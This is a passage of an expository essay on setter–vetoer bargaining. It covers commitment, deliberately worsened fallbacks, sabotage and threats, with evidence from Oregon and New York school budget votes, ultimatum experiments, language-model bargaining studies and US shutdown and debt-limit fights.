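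Commitment works even when the setter knows everything about the vetoer. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) imagines a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay only $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. He needs the bet because the seller would not believe him if he only announced his limit. With the bet in place, a price of $17,000 would cost him $22,000 in all, so he would refuse it. A seller who would rather take $16,000 than lose the sale has to accept.

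A vetoer can also commit itself by sending an agent to negotiate. Schelling describes two ways this helps. The agent may have instructions that nobody can change in time, like a buyer whose board of directors has set a price limit and will not meet again for months. Or the agent may have different incentives from the vetoer. An insurance company can threaten to go to court more convincingly than a motorist can, because it has a reputation to protect in later cases.

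Suppose the vetoer's ideal point is 60, the fallback is 0 and the setter wants 100. If the vetoer decides for itself, the outcome is 100. If it hands the decision to an agent whose ideal point is 30, the setter can get no more than 60, which is what the vetoer wants. An agent at 20 would be too tough, because the setter could then get only 40. In general, the best agent's ideal point is halfway between the fallback and the vetoer's own ideal point.

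However, a tougher agent does not help if they dread the fallback as much as the vetoer does. Suppose the fallback is a blackout, which both the town and its agent count as an 80-point loss. An agent at 30 would then accept anything up to 110, and the grid operator would still get 100. The town would need an agent who minded the blackout less, or one whose instructions ruled out accepting such a proposal.

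Schelling stresses that a commitment works only if the other side can see it and nobody can easily undo it. In his example, a house buyer bets a third person that he will not pay more than $16,000. The seller could undo this commitment by offering the third person a small sum to release the buyer from the bet, and threatening otherwise to sell for $16,000, which would leave the third person with nothing. Dutta, in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, formalizes Schelling's idea in a model where negotiators can commit themselves because backing down carries a penalty.

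Both sides may also commit at the same time. If the buyer commits to paying no more than $16,000 and the seller commits to taking no less than $19,000 before either hears from the other, there is no sale, even if both would have preferred $17,500 to walking away.

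## When the proposer can choose or worsen the fallback

So far the setter has had to take the fallback as given. If it can make the fallback worse, it may get better terms, depending on whether it has to do so before or after the vetoer refuses.

| Where the fallback comes from | Example | What follows a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| The law fixes it | Oregon's limit on school taxes | The limit applies |
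| It comes from the past | An old immigration law that no longer works well | The old law stays in force |
| The setter worsens it before proposing | A grid operator stops maintaining a town's backup generators | The town has no working generators |
| The setter imposes it after a refusal | The operator cuts off the power | The operator has to decide whether to do it |

The operator's threat to cut off the power is the only example in which the town has to ask whether the operator would really act. In the others, the fallback takes effect automatically.

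Under Oregon's tax limit, as Romer and Rosenthal describe it (slightly simplified), a district could spend without a vote up to its 1916 budget compounded at 6 percent a year. By 1978 that was about 37 times the 1916 budget, but it bore no relation to what the schools then cost. A district that had been tiny in 1916 could therefore have a very low fallback even though its board had done nothing to lower it.

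### A fallback that gets worse by itself

Laws often work less well as the world changes. In *Policy Decay and Political Competition*, Callander and Martin (2025) add this decay to Romer and Rosenthal's model by giving each policy a quality as well as a position on the line. Quality falls by a random amount each period, which hurts both sides equally, and only new legislation can restore it.

Suppose the vetoer is at 50, the setter at 80 and the current policy at 60. Without decay, the policy would stay at 60, because the vetoer would reject any move toward the setter. But if decay has made the policy worse by the equivalent of 5 points, the vetoer will accept a well-functioning policy at 65, which leaves it no worse off. After another 5 points of decay, it will accept 70. Callander and Martin prove that if the same party always proposes, policy moves only toward that party's ideal point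 and then stays there.

The result changes if voters blame the setter for the decay. Callander and Martin consider a version in which the right to propose passes to the other party whenever decay goes unrepaired. The vetoer can then gain by refusing, so the setter often has to make concessions to get a repair through. In one numerical example, a setter whose policy is already at its ideal point has to concede more than 94 percent of the time. It moves policy back toward that point in occasional large jumps, when the decay is so bad that the vetoer would rather accept a large change than wait.

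In 2024, Republicans in the US Senate blocked a border security bill that would have given their party much of what it had long wanted. They did so after Donald Trump argued that passing it would help Joe Biden win re-election. A bad fallback therefore helps a setter only if the setter can politically survive the refusal.

Callander and Martin assume that every new proposal has full quality, which rules out deliberate damage. They leave that question to future research.

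### Lowering the fallback before proposing

The setter can gain by deliberately damaging the fallback. Suppose the vetoer is again at 50 and the setter at 80, with the fallback at 40, so the outcome is 60. As before, each point the fallback drops moves the outcome one point toward the setter, until the fallback reaches 20.

If proposals sometimes fail for unrelated reasons, such as a low turnout among supporters, the setter may have to live with the fallback it has damaged. Let *r* be the fixed probability of a refusal and *d* the number of points, up to 20, by which the setter lowers the fallback. The setter ends up 20 − *d* points from its ideal if the proposal passes and 40 + *d* points away if it fails. Its average distance is

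(1 − *r*)(20 − *d*) + *r*(40 + *d*) = 20 + 20*r* − (1 − 2*r*)*d*.

Lowering the fallback therefore helps only if *r* is below one half.

| Chance of refusal | Average distance with a fallback of 40 | Average distance with a fallback of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 10% | 22 | 6 |
| 25% | 25 | 15 |
| 50% | 30 | 30 |
| 75% | 35 | 45 |

If each point of lowering also costs the setter *t*, it pays only when

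1 − 2*r* > *t*.

With a 20 percent chance of refusal, lowering the fallback by one point is worth 0.6 to the setter. The setter will lower it all the way to 20 if it must give up 0.5 for each point, and leave it alone if it must give up 0.7.

However, worsening the fallback may also raise the chance of refusal. People in ultimatum games turn down offers they consider unfair, and a vetoer who has watched the setter worsen the fallback may be angry enough to do the same. If lowering the fallback to 20 raises the chance of refusal from 10 to 40 percent, the setter's average distance rises from 22 to 24, and it would have done better to leave the fallback alone.

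The figure of one half also applies only if the damage hurts the setter as much as the vetoer. A grid operator, for example, may not care whether a town's backup generators work. If the damage hurts only the vetoer, each point of damage gains the setter 1 − *r*, so the setter benefits from doing it whenever 1 − *r* is greater than *t*. Even with a 60 percent chance of refusal, the operator would do the damage if *t* were below 0.4.

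Legislators can write a bad fallback into law in advance. Under a sunset clause, a state agency closes on a set date unless the legislature renews it. In a study described by the Mercatus Center, the economists Brian Baugus and Feler Bose see the reviews before these dates as a bargaining tool that gives the legislature a credible veto and more influence over agencies that would otherwise answer mainly to the governor.

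A setter who has lowered the fallback from 40 to 20 can present its proposal of 80 as an offer, since accepting it leaves the vetoer no worse off than refusing. But the vetoer has still lost 20 points compared with the original fallback. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued that whether a proposal is an offer or a threat depends on the baseline, which is what would otherwise have happened in the normal or morally expected course of events. The setter's proposal is an offer if the baseline is 20, but part of a threat if the baseline is 40. A related problem arises in law, where, according to the legal scholar Elhauge, it is easy to condemn a threat to do something illegal but harder to say when a threat of lawful action is coercive.

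### Policy sabotage

Most formal work on deliberate damage concerns opposition parties and officials who try to make a government's policies fail. Hirsch and Kastellec (2022), in *A theory of policy sabotage*, ask why this would work if voters can see it. In their model, an incumbent politician has either high or low ability, which affects the chance that a policy succeeds. A saboteur who prefers the challenger's ideology can make the policy fail without effort, but also values successful policies, so sabotage involves a sacrifice. The voter sees the sabotage and the result, then keeps or replaces the incumbent.

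Suppose policies succeed 80 percent of the time under an able incumbent and 40 percent of the time under a less able one, and the voter reelects an incumbent who is at least 50 percent likely to be able. If the saboteur knows no more about the incumbent than the voter does, the voter learns nothing about the incumbent's ability from the sabotage and keeps the same opinion.

| Voter's initial belief that the incumbent is able | Belief after a success | Belief after a failure | Chance of re-election without sabotage | Chance of re-election with sabotage |
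|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33% | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | 57% | 18% | 56% | 0 |
| 60% | 75% | 33% | 64% | 100% |
| 90% | 95% | 75% | 100% | 100% |

Sabotage helps only against the incumbent at 40 percent, whom Hirsch and Kastellec would call "somewhat unpopular", because this incumbent needs a success to survive and sabotage prevents one. At 60 percent it backfires, because the voter never sees the policy fail on its own, which would have changed their mind. At 20 or 90 percent it destroys a useful policy without affecting the election.

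A saboteur who knows the incumbent's ability reveals some of what it knows by acting. If the incumbent is somewhat unpopular, there are three equilibria, in which the saboteur never, always or sometimes acts. In the third, with the numbers above, it sabotages an able incumbent half the time and a less able one a third of the time. Sabotage therefore raises the voter's estimate of the probability that the incumbent is able from 40 to 50 percent. The saboteur still acts because a success would help the incumbent's chances even more.

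In *Dynamic Policy Sabotage*, Gieczewski and Li (2020) add timing and let the incumbent choose whether to enact the policy. Sabotage takes effort and delays any visible success. The opposition leaves very popular policies alone, since voters would re-elect the incumbent even without a success. It sabotages moderately popular ones, and puts in more effort as a fixed election date approaches. Early sabotage may be wasted because a good policy can still succeed later, whereas preventing a success just before the election decides the result. If nobody knows when the election will be, sabotage tends to decline over time, as everyone grows more doubtful that the policy works.

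The prospect of sabotage can also deter an incumbent from enacting a policy. In the model, an incumbent who does nothing has an even chance of re-election. A policy with a 60 percent chance of succeeding in time is therefore worth enacting, but not if sabotage would cut that chance to 45 percent. An opposition without enough votes to block a bill may thus still have something close to a veto over it. The model gives the opposition no way to use this blocking power to get a policy of its own.

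Officials can damage services less visibly. In 2021, sanitation workers in parts of New York City left trash uncollected for more than a week around the start of a vaccine mandate for city employees. Heo and Wirsching, in *Bureaucratic Resistance and Policy Inefficiency*, model cases like this, in which voters can't tell whether to blame a reform or the officials carrying it out for poor service. Officials have the strongest incentive to resist when voters are undecided about the reform. But if the reform is popular, resistance can hurt them, because a politician can blame its failures on the officials and so has more reason to enact it even if it is bad. Officials would then be better off if they could promise not to interfere.

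All three models are about influencing an election. None includes a deal the target could accept to end the damage, so they do not show that a setter could use sabotage to get better terms.

### Threats that the setter must carry out

Suppose the setter at 80 leaves the fallback at 40 but threatens to lower it to 20 if the vetoer refuses 80. After a refusal, the setter would leave the fallback at 40, because 40 is closer than 20 to what it wants. The vetoer can work this out, so the setter gets only 60. If the setter had lowered the fallback before making its proposal, it would have got 80.

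In an example from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Alice and Bob have $10,000 each, and Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money but costs her $500 to press. She threatens to press it unless Bob pays her $1,000. If he refuses, pressing the button gains her nothing and loses her $500. In *Threats Without Binding Commitment*, Shavell and Spier (2002) show that a threat that is costly to carry out cannot extract any money if the threatener cannot commit to carrying it out.

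Some punishments cost the setter nothing. *A Carrot and Stick Approach to Agenda-Setting* (Dahm and Glazer, 2015) describes a setter who makes one proposal in each of two periods to a legislature of three. Each proposal taxes every legislator a third of a dollar and divides the proceeds. In the second period the setter needs two votes, so he gives two legislators their money back and keeps what he took from the third. He doesn't care which one he leaves out, so he can credibly threaten to leave out anyone who opposed him in the first period. To avoid being left out, all three may vote in the first period for a proposal that makes each of them worse off.

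Dahm and Glazer argue that Romer and Rosenthal underestimated the setter's power by ignoring punishments of this kind. They mention Senator James Buckley, who tried to delete 44 public works projects in committee. The other members voted down all his amendments but cut the projects in his own state. The setter has less power if the law entitles legislators to certain benefits whatever they do, because he has less to withhold. A secret ballot alone may not protect legislators.

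If carrying out the threat would hurt the setter, it has to bind itself to doing so. Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, retells a scene from a Joseph Conrad novel in which a bomb-maker walks past the London police with nitroglycerin in his jacket and his hand on the detonator. They don't dare seize him because they believe he would blow himself up along with them. This is deterrence, because the bomb-maker only needs the police to do nothing. Using a threat to make someone act, which Schelling calls *compellence*, is usually harder because the threatener has to start something and keep it up until the other side complies.

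The bomb-maker would not survive carrying out his threat. A setter who wants concessions usually has to outlast the vetoer. If a blackout would bankrupt the grid operator in a month and the town could manage for two months, the town can wait.

A setter can also threaten to take a risk. *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments* (Schwarz and Sonin, 2004) shows that a threat to hurt both sides can work if the threatener can take a visible step that only might lead to disaster. Suppose Alice alters her button so that each press has a 1 percent chance of working, and costs her the $500 only if it does. Each press then costs her $5 on average and Bob $100. If Bob expects her to press it whenever he fails to pay, he will pay up to $100 each time. Alice will press it if she expects this to keep the payments coming. But if Bob does not expect her to press it, he pays nothing, so the result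 depends on their expectations. Schwarz and Sonin make the same point about a manager, who may get more work out of an employee with small penalties than with firing as the only punishment.

### Why paying once does not end the threat

The vetoer must also believe that giving in will prevent the harm. Schelling argues in *The Diplomacy of Violence* that every threat needs a matching assurance, because the harm has to depend on what the victim does.

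The blackout example can show how much this matters. Let *b* be the chance that the operator cuts the power if the town refuses, and *a* the chance that it cuts the power even if the town agrees. If the town's loss from a blackout is *L* and its ideal terms are 50, it will accept terms up to

50 + (*b* − *a*)*L*.

If *L* is 30 and the town fully believes both the threat and the promise, the operator gets 80. The operator gets 65 if the town thinks there is only an even chance that the operator will carry out the threat, or if the threat is certain but the town thinks there is an even chance of a blackout after it agrees. If a blackout is equally likely whether or not the town agrees, the town has no reason to concede anything.

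A voter who accepts a school budget of 60 may have 60 as the fallback next year, but giving in to a threat does not improve the victim's fallback. After Bob pays $1,000, Alice still has the button and he still has $9,000 to lose, so she can make the same demand tomorrow.

Suppose a blackmailer could sell a story for $1,000, at a cost to the victim of $5,000. Because selling the story is profitable, the threat to sell it is believable, but a promise not to sell it isn't. If the two will deal with each other for a known number of months, the blackmailer will sell the story in the last month whatever the victim has paid. The victim therefore won't pay in that month, so the blackmailer has no reason to wait for it. The same reasoning applies to each earlier month, back to the first. Shavell and Spier find that in this situation the victim pays nothing and the threatener carries out the threat.

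Small regular payments can keep the blackmailer from selling the story if they have no known end. Suppose the blackmailer values money next month at 99 percent of money today. Payments of $11 a month, starting next month, are then worth $1,089 today, which is more than the story would fetch. The victim would rather pay them than lose $5,000. The blackmailer holds back because selling the story would end the payments.

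Schwarz and Sonin apply this to a country that can start a war, and note that some medieval cities bought peace from stronger neighbors with annual contributions. If payments make the aggressor stronger, they worsen the victim's next fallback. A stream of payments can still keep the peace if both sides care only about average gains and losses, but it may not if they are risk-averse. A single payment works in the unusual case where it removes the reason to attack. Schwarz and Sonin repeat a legend that the Romans gave Attila all their gold, which left him less to conquer.

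### Investing in a better fallback

A vetoer who expects a threat can prepare by improving or protecting its fallback. With the vetoer at 50, the setter at 80 and a fallback of 20, the outcome is 80. If the vetoer first raises the fallback to 35, for instance by building its own generators, the outcome falls to 65, even if it never uses the generators. If the fallback is already 40 and the vetoer secures an alternative at 40 that the setter can't touch, the outcome stays at 60 however much the setter damages the vetoer's other options.

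Small investments in improving the fallback may be useless when it is very bad. Suppose the fallback is 0 and each point of improvement lowers the vetoer's payoff by half a point. Raising the fallback to 20 doesn't help the vetoer, because the setter still gets 80. Raising it to 30 lowers the vetoer's payoff by 15 points and moves the outcome only 10 points, to 70. The vetoer gains overall only if it raises the fallback above 40.

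Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, reach a more encouraging conclusion about small investments. They model a dominant country that threatens to cut others off from something it supplies, such as a payment system. Its power over another country depends on how much worse off that country would be without access. This power falls steeply once some alternative exists, so a dominant country with 85 percent of the supply has much less power than one with 95 percent. The two results differ partly because the setter at 80 has no use for the extra power that a fallback of 0 gives it. The dominant country always wants more, so any improvement in the alternative reduces what it can demand.

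Countries can also invest too much in defenses against threats. A payment system works better the more people use it, so each country that switches to its own makes the shared one less useful to everyone else. In the simplest version of the model, every country cuts itself off completely, and all of them end up worse off than they would be with no threats and no defenses.

The dominant country may therefore gain by limiting its own threats, for example through an international organization whose rules bind it. The setter at 80 can gain in the same way. If the fallback is 20 and each point of improvement takes half a point of investment, the vetoer would invest 15 points to raise the fallback to 50, and the outcome would be 50. If the setter can bind itself never to ask for more than 64, the vetoer would end up only 14 points from its ideal. That is less than the 15 points it would have to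 invest, so it doesn't invest, and the setter gets 64.

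## Evidence from school budgets and laboratory bargaining

Oregon's schools offer an unusually good test of the setter model. Each district's fallback depended on its budget in 1916, which had little to do with what its voters wanted half a century later. Researchers can therefore compare boards that faced similar voters but very different fallbacks.

### What the threat of closure was worth

Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, studied 111 Oregon school districts that voted on budgets in 1971, when a board could hold up to six elections a year. Sixty-nine districts passed a budget on the first try, 25 on the second, 13 on the third and 4 on the fourth. The threat of closure was real, because budget defeats had shut schools in some Oregon districts for several months.

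School boards' first proposals averaged $957 per student. Ladha and colleagues estimated that a fallback below about $211 per student was too low to keep the schools open. After allowing for income, tax costs and the number of children per family, they found that boards with fallbacks just below that amount proposed about 14 percent more than boards with fallbacks just above it. The range of uncertainty around that estimate is about 4 to 25 percent.

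This effect is small for a fallback as bad as closed schools. The percentage applies to the budget as voters saw it, which left out nearly all state aid and averaged $734 per student. The difference was about $105 per student, or 11 percent of total spending. In the simple model, each dollar cut from the fallback budget lets the board ask for one dollar more. If closed schools were as bad for voters as a budget of zero, a board just below the line could have asked for $211 more per student than a board just above it, twice the estimated difference.

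The 14 percent leaves out some of what boards gained from their sole power to propose, because boards on both sides of the line had that power.

Where the fallback budget was high enough to keep schools open, the results fit the simple model less well. A fallback 10 percent higher was associated with a proposal about 2 percent higher, but in the model, a setter who knows what voters want has to propose less as the fallback rises. Romer and Rosenthal had shown that when turnout is uncertain, a higher fallback could either raise or lower the proposal. The Oregon data therefore support a jump in budgets where schools would otherwise close, but not a steady dollar-for-dollar drop in proposals as the fallback rises.

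Voters did restrain the boards. Ladha and colleagues estimate that asking for $50 too much per student would cut the expected yes vote from 53.5 to 44.6 percent. The boards also seem to have wanted more money than they could get without a vote. *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions* (Romer, Rosenthal and Munley 1987) reports that Oregon districts that held no vote spent over 99 percent of the amount the law allowed without one.

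### State aid that voters overlooked

Boards had another advantage that the simple model leaves out. Voters acted as if state aid, which averaged $229 per student, did not exist. A board could therefore add the aid to its budget instead of using it to lower local taxes, which raised proposals by about 30 percent.

State aid also continued after voters rejected a budget, so the true fallback was better than they believed. If voters had taken the aid into account, nearly every district would have been above the $211 line. In a substantial number of districts, the threat of closure therefore depended on voters' mistaken belief about what would happen if they refused. Ladha and colleagues inferred this belief from the budgets rather than by asking voters.

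Stevens and Mason (1996), in *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending*, found that large Oregon districts between 1981 and 1986 instead used nearly all their state aid to replace local property tax. But these districts also used low fallback budgets and implicit threats of closure to get more spending than the median voter wanted. The earlier finding about closure has therefore held up better than the one about state aid.

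### Asking again after a defeat

Most boards that lost their first vote in 1971 made little or no cut to their proposals, even though a defeat should suggest that they had asked for too much. Of the 42 boards, 16 proposed the same budget again, three proposed slightly more, and only ten cut by more than 2 percent. The average proposal fell from $985 per student to $973. Ladha and colleagues found no clear sign that boards responded to the size of their defeat, although with so few repeat elections they could have missed a modest response.

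All 42 boards eventually passed a budget. Ladha and colleagues suggest that boards expected a more favorable turnout the next time. In a Michigan district that Daniel Rubinfeld studied, a budget failed and then passed unchanged, apparently because more women with school-age children voted. In some Oregon districts, the number of no votes fell even though turnout rose substantially, so some voters may have changed their minds as school closure approached.

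The haggling models assume that a vetoer's preferences stay the same from one offer to the next. But if voters grow more afraid of the fallback as it approaches, a setter can benefit from repeating its demand. The Sandy board tried this in 1985 by putting the same request to voters after the schools had closed.

### When Oregon raised the fallback

Districts with low fallbacks may also have differed from the others in some other way. The safety net, in force from 1987 to 1990, provides a second test. Across the state, it raised fallbacks that had often been zero or very low to at least the previous year's spending, with no adjustment for inflation. Corcoran and colleagues found that the amount boards could win by threatening closure dropped sharply, as the model predicts.

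The amendment also took away the option of closing schools. It required a board about to run out of money to levy the tax and adjust its budget to keep the schools open, according to the ballot title given in Ballotpedia's *Oregon Measure 2, Continue School District Property Taxes Amendment (May 1987)*.

Refusing a levy could still lead to cuts in staff and services. *Oregon tackles school-funding reform*, in The Christian Science Monitor, reported that 37 of the state's 304 districts were relying on the safety net in September 1987, and that critics were calling it a "safety noose". In Hillsboro, parents complained of "blackmail" when the school year began without buses. Two weeks later, voters rejected a $2.5 million levy, and the district cut 50 teachers and all sports. In La Grande, students lost band, choir, drama and every other after-school activity after a levy was defeated.

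A board's earlier choices now affected its fallback too. Gresham and Oregon City had used other money to lower their levies the year before, so they had less to fall back on when voters refused an increase. Such a rule gives a board a reason to keep its levy high even when it could manage with less.

Oregon schools closed only nine times between 1976 and the safety net's first year. This is consistent with the model, in which a bad fallback can raise budgets without taking effect.

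### New York's milder fallback

In New York, a school board that loses a budget vote can adopt a contingency budget, which keeps the schools open but may cut extras such as sports. Romer and colleagues studied 544 districts there in the 1975–76 school year. Voters rejected the first proposal in 142 districts. Twenty-two of those boards went straight to a contingency budget, and 120 tried again, 65 of them successfully. After further votes in some districts, 60 ended up on contingency budgets.

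Romer and colleagues found no important difference in spending between those 60 districts and the rest. The model can produce the same result, so this isn't clear evidence that the fallback hardly matters. Suppose the median voter wants 50. If the fallback is 52, the board can't pass anything higher, so it spends 52 under a contingency budget. If the fallback is 48, the board can get voters to approve 52, and spending is the same.

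The vote margins are more informative. A board that wants the largest possible budget will ask for as much as a bare majority will accept, so its votes should be close, while a board that proposes what the median voter wants should usually win comfortably. By this test, large districts behaved more like budget-maximizers than small ones did.

| Students in the district | Expected yes vote on the first proposal |
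|---|---|
| 500 | 65% |
| 3,179 (the average) | 54.6% |
| 6,873 | 50% |
| 20,000 | 43.7% |

A district with 10,000 students also spent about 10 percent more per student than a similar district with 1,000.

However, votes may be closer in large districts because their voters disagree more. Romer and colleagues concluded that this was the main reason size mattered, although a model that also allowed for more ambitious boards and differences in demand fitted the data better. Second votes give stronger evidence that boards maximize budgets. They averaged about 50 percent yes in districts of every size, whereas a board that had merely misjudged the median voter should have corrected its proposal and won easily.

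New York voters now reject far fewer school budgets. Ehrenberg, Ehrenberg and colleagues found in *Why Do School District Budget Referenda Fail?* (2004) that fewer than 70 percent of the state's budgets passed in 1978 and 1994, but more than 90 percent passed in 1998 and 1999. In May 2026, voters approved 645 budgets and rejected 29, the state teachers' union, NYSUT, reported in *95.7 Percent Passage Rate for School Budgets 2026* (2026). Of the 40 budgets that exceeded the state's tax limit and therefore needed 60 percent of the vote, 14 failed, compared with 15 of the other 634.

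*New Yorkers back public schools in state's budget revotes* (Belmont, 2026) reports that 82 percent of revised budgets passed in June, including the one in New Lebanon, where the first proposal had fallen just short of 60 percent.

These pass rates do not show how much power the boards have. In the simple model, a setter who knows voters' preferences always wins, whether it gets its ideal budget or only slightly more than the fallback. New York boards also have good reasons to be cautious. They get only one revote, and a contingency budget becomes the base for next year's proposal. Ehrenberg and colleagues found that a defeat in one year makes another defeat more likely the next.

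### Refusing unfair offers when a lot is at stake

Laboratory experiments let researchers set the fallback themselves. In the ultimatum game, a refusal leaves both players with nothing. Proposers typically offered about 40 percent of the sum in the 37 studies that Oosterbeek and colleagues reviewed in 2004, and people often reject offers below 30 percent, according to the encyclopedia article *Ultimatum game*.

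Lisa Cameron (1995), in *Raising the Stakes in the Ultimatum Game*, tested whether people refuse offers only because the sums are small. She ran the game in Indonesia with sums of up to three times what the average participant spent in a month. Responders were as willing to refuse a given percentage as they were at low stakes, and proposers became slightly more generous.

In *Stakes matter in ultimatum games*, Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues used still larger sums and designed their experiment to produce many low offers. Responders refused more than a quarter of the offers when the sum was about a month's income. With about a year's income at stake, they refused only one of 24 offers, according to the summary in *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)* (2015).

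One explanation is that people will give up only a limited amount to punish unfairness. Someone willing to give up $50 would refuse $20 out of $100 but accept $2,000 out of $10,000. The result comes from only 24 decisions, and the responders risked losing a windfall rather than something they already depended on. But it suggests that anger at an unfair proposal protects vetoers least when the fallback is worst.

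### Why proposers get less in complicated games

Niskanen assumed that an agency with sole control over proposals could impose its favorite of the outcomes that voters prefer to the fallback. Eavey and Miller (1983) tested this in experiments in *Bureaucratic Agenda Control* and found that agenda control let a setter bargain with the voters, but not impose its favorite outcome on them.

*Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (Agranov, Ali and colleagues, 2025) examines one reason why proposers may get less than theory predicts. In its example, Alice, Bob and Carol have up to three rounds to divide a dollar, and any proposal with two votes passes. Alice proposes first, then Bob, then Carol. Suppose that if all three proposals fail, Alice gets 20 cents, Bob 30 and Carol 40.

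Carol has the best fallback and makes the last proposal, but in the first round she has no reason to refuse even if Alice asks for the whole dollar. In the third round Carol would offer Alice 20 cents, keep 80 and leave Bob with nothing. Bob can prevent this in the second round by offering Alice the same 20 cents and keeping 80 himself, so Carol would get nothing by refusing Alice's proposal.

Few people reason this way. Agranov and colleagues ran games of one, two and three rounds with experienced players at two California universities. The table shows the Caltech results for proposals designed to win the weaker partner's vote while giving the third player almost nothing.

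| Rounds in the game | Average share the proposer asked for | Proposals that split the money about equally between the two partners |
|---|---|---|
| One | 77% | 9% |
| Two | 69% | 7% |
| Three | just over 50% | 62% |

At the University of California, Irvine, where students have lower average mathematics scores, equal splits became common in the two-round games. At both universities, first proposers in three-round games received less than half the money on average.

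A general taste for fairness can't explain this by itself, because the same students asked for much more in the simple games. Voters, too, considered fairness only when the games became harder. In those games they were also less likely to recognize when their position was weak, so an ambitious proposal was more likely to fail. Given how people voted, proposers were close to right to ask for less.

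A cleverer proposer therefore might not have done much better. In theory, a setter can win everything over several rounds, but only if voters see how weak they are. Nunnari's experiment also suggests that real groups are harder to exploit than the theory implies, since equal divisions lasted longer than predicted.

### Language models as proposers and voters

In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Fuad Ali (2026) had a language model play all three members of a group and told it to get the best payoff for the people each member represented. One member requested a plan, another chose the only proposal, and all three voted on it. In one game, a single no vote would trigger the fallback, and the payoffs were as follows.

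| Plan | Setter | Member making the request | Third member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 |
| Plan requested | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| Plan proposed | 77 | 33 | 71 |
| Another available plan | 57 | 47 | 50 |

The setter proposed the plan that would give it 77, but the second member vetoed the plan and everyone got the fallback. The setter could have proposed the plan that would give it 57, which was better than the fallback for all three. The setter made the same mistake as the "sincere" Congress that passes its favorite bill without considering the president's veto.

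This happened often in 60 games with Qwen3-Next-80B, a model from Alibaba. When the setter saw the payoffs and a reminder that it needed three votes, only 6 games ended in a plan that helped everyone. When it also saw how many members each plan would help, the number rose to 31. Picking one of the four plans at random would have put such a plan to a vote about half the time.

The voters, by contrast, behaved almost exactly as the simple model assumes. Across both versions of the 60 games, they approved all 37 proposals that helped everyone. The member who stood to lose vetoed each of the other 83. The veto gave that member blocking power but not directive power, because it could not put the member's own request on the ballot.

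Ali also compared voting rules in 12 games with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, running each game twice under each rule. Under majority rule, 15 of 24 proposals passed, and all of them left one member worse off than the fallback. Under unanimity, only two passed, and both helped everyone. The veto prevented harm, but most games ended without an agreement that would have benefited all three members.

In these games, voters compared the proposal directly with the fallback, and the setter could make only one final offer. Both models were also well behind the strongest systems of late 2026, so their poor proposals are weak evidence about what a more capable AI setter would do.

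Longer negotiations have produced mixed results. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues found that language models could accurately work out what the other side valued but did not reliably use this to get better deals. The opening offers largely determined the final agreements. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), all 1,440 negotiations between GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3-Max ended in agreement, but the models got very unequal shares of the gains. Those shares reflect the instructions for each role as well as the models' own tendencies.

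A language model can also reject an offer for reasons other than its payoff. In the ultimatum games of *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models rejected unfair offers more often after prompts meant to induce sadness or disgust, as people do. The models may have learned this pattern from descriptions of human experiments in their training data.

*Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) describes a study in which a language model divided $10 on one person's behalf and another person could accept or refuse. Participants considered it more appropriate to refuse an offer from the model than one from a person. Their answers concern what is acceptable in a $10 game, and people who depended on an AI for something important might still accept an unfair proposal from it.

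## Evidence from government shutdowns, sanctions and military threats

Oregon's school boards benefited from a fallback they had not created. In national and international politics, a party can often bring about a bad fallback itself by withholding votes, restoring sanctions or sending troops, but it may still not get what it asks for.

### Shutdowns and the debt limit

If the US Congress does nothing, two very bad fallbacks can take effect. If it passes no spending bill, agencies without funding must suspend nonessential work. If it doesn't raise the legal limit on federal borrowing, the Treasury eventually cannot pay what the government already owes. Either chamber can block a bill that would prevent these outcomes, and so can a large minority in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes out of 100.

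| Fallback | Demand | Who was hurt | What the party making the demand got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default, threatened in 2011 | Republicans wanted spending cuts larger than the rise in the debt limit | A deal came before any default | Ten years of spending caps, with more cuts to follow |
| 16-day shutdown in 2013, with default also threatened | Republicans wanted to defund or delay the Affordable Care Act | Federal workers and people who needed closed services | Stricter income checks for people receiving health-insurance subsidies |
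| Default, threatened in 2023 | Republicans wanted spending cuts | A deal came before any default | Spending caps and the return of some unspent funds |
| 43-day shutdown in 2025 | Democrats wanted to extend health-insurance tax credits | Federal workers, air travelers, people relying on food aid | A Senate vote, which they lost, and the reversal of layoffs |
| 76-day Homeland Security shutdown in 2026 | Democrats wanted limits on immigration agents | Staff in the Coast Guard, airport security and disaster relief | No limits |

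The 2011 deal was the most successful of these threats. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Budget Control Act of 2011*, the law allowed at least $2.1 trillion of extra borrowing. It capped annual spending for ten years, which was expected to save $917 billion, and provided for automatic cuts if Congress did not find at least another $1.2 trillion in savings. Together, these savings slightly exceeded the minimum increase in the debt limit, so Republicans got roughly the ratio of savings to borrowing they had asked for. Nolen's summary for CBS News notes that Speaker John Boehner claimed to have got 98 percent of what he wanted. That was partly a boast, since the law promised only a vote on a balanced-budget amendment and later Congresses loosened the caps.

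In return for conceding, President Obama also got an easier way to raise the debt limit. After a first increase of $400 billion, the limit would rise further unless Congress voted to stop it and then overrode his veto by two-thirds in each chamber. Congressional inaction, which had threatened a default, would now raise the limit, so Obama could expect the deal to end the danger for more than a year.

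In 2013, House Republicans had both a shutdown and an approaching debt limit to bargain with, yet they won almost nothing. Their demand was harder for Obama to accept than the spending caps they had sought in 2011. Caps can be set higher or lower, and he had already accepted that the deficit should fall, whereas defunding the health law would have undone his main achievement. He had also concluded from 2011 that making concessions to avoid a default would invite the same threat again, and he refused to negotiate over the debt limit. Two episodes are too few to tell whether the demand or his refusal mattered more.

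The 2011 law made automatic cuts the fallback and split them equally between defense and other spending, so that both parties would prefer to agree on something else. A committee with equal numbers from each party had to find an alternative, but it failed, and the cuts began in 2013. No member had the sole right to propose, and neither party disliked the cuts enough to accept the other's terms.

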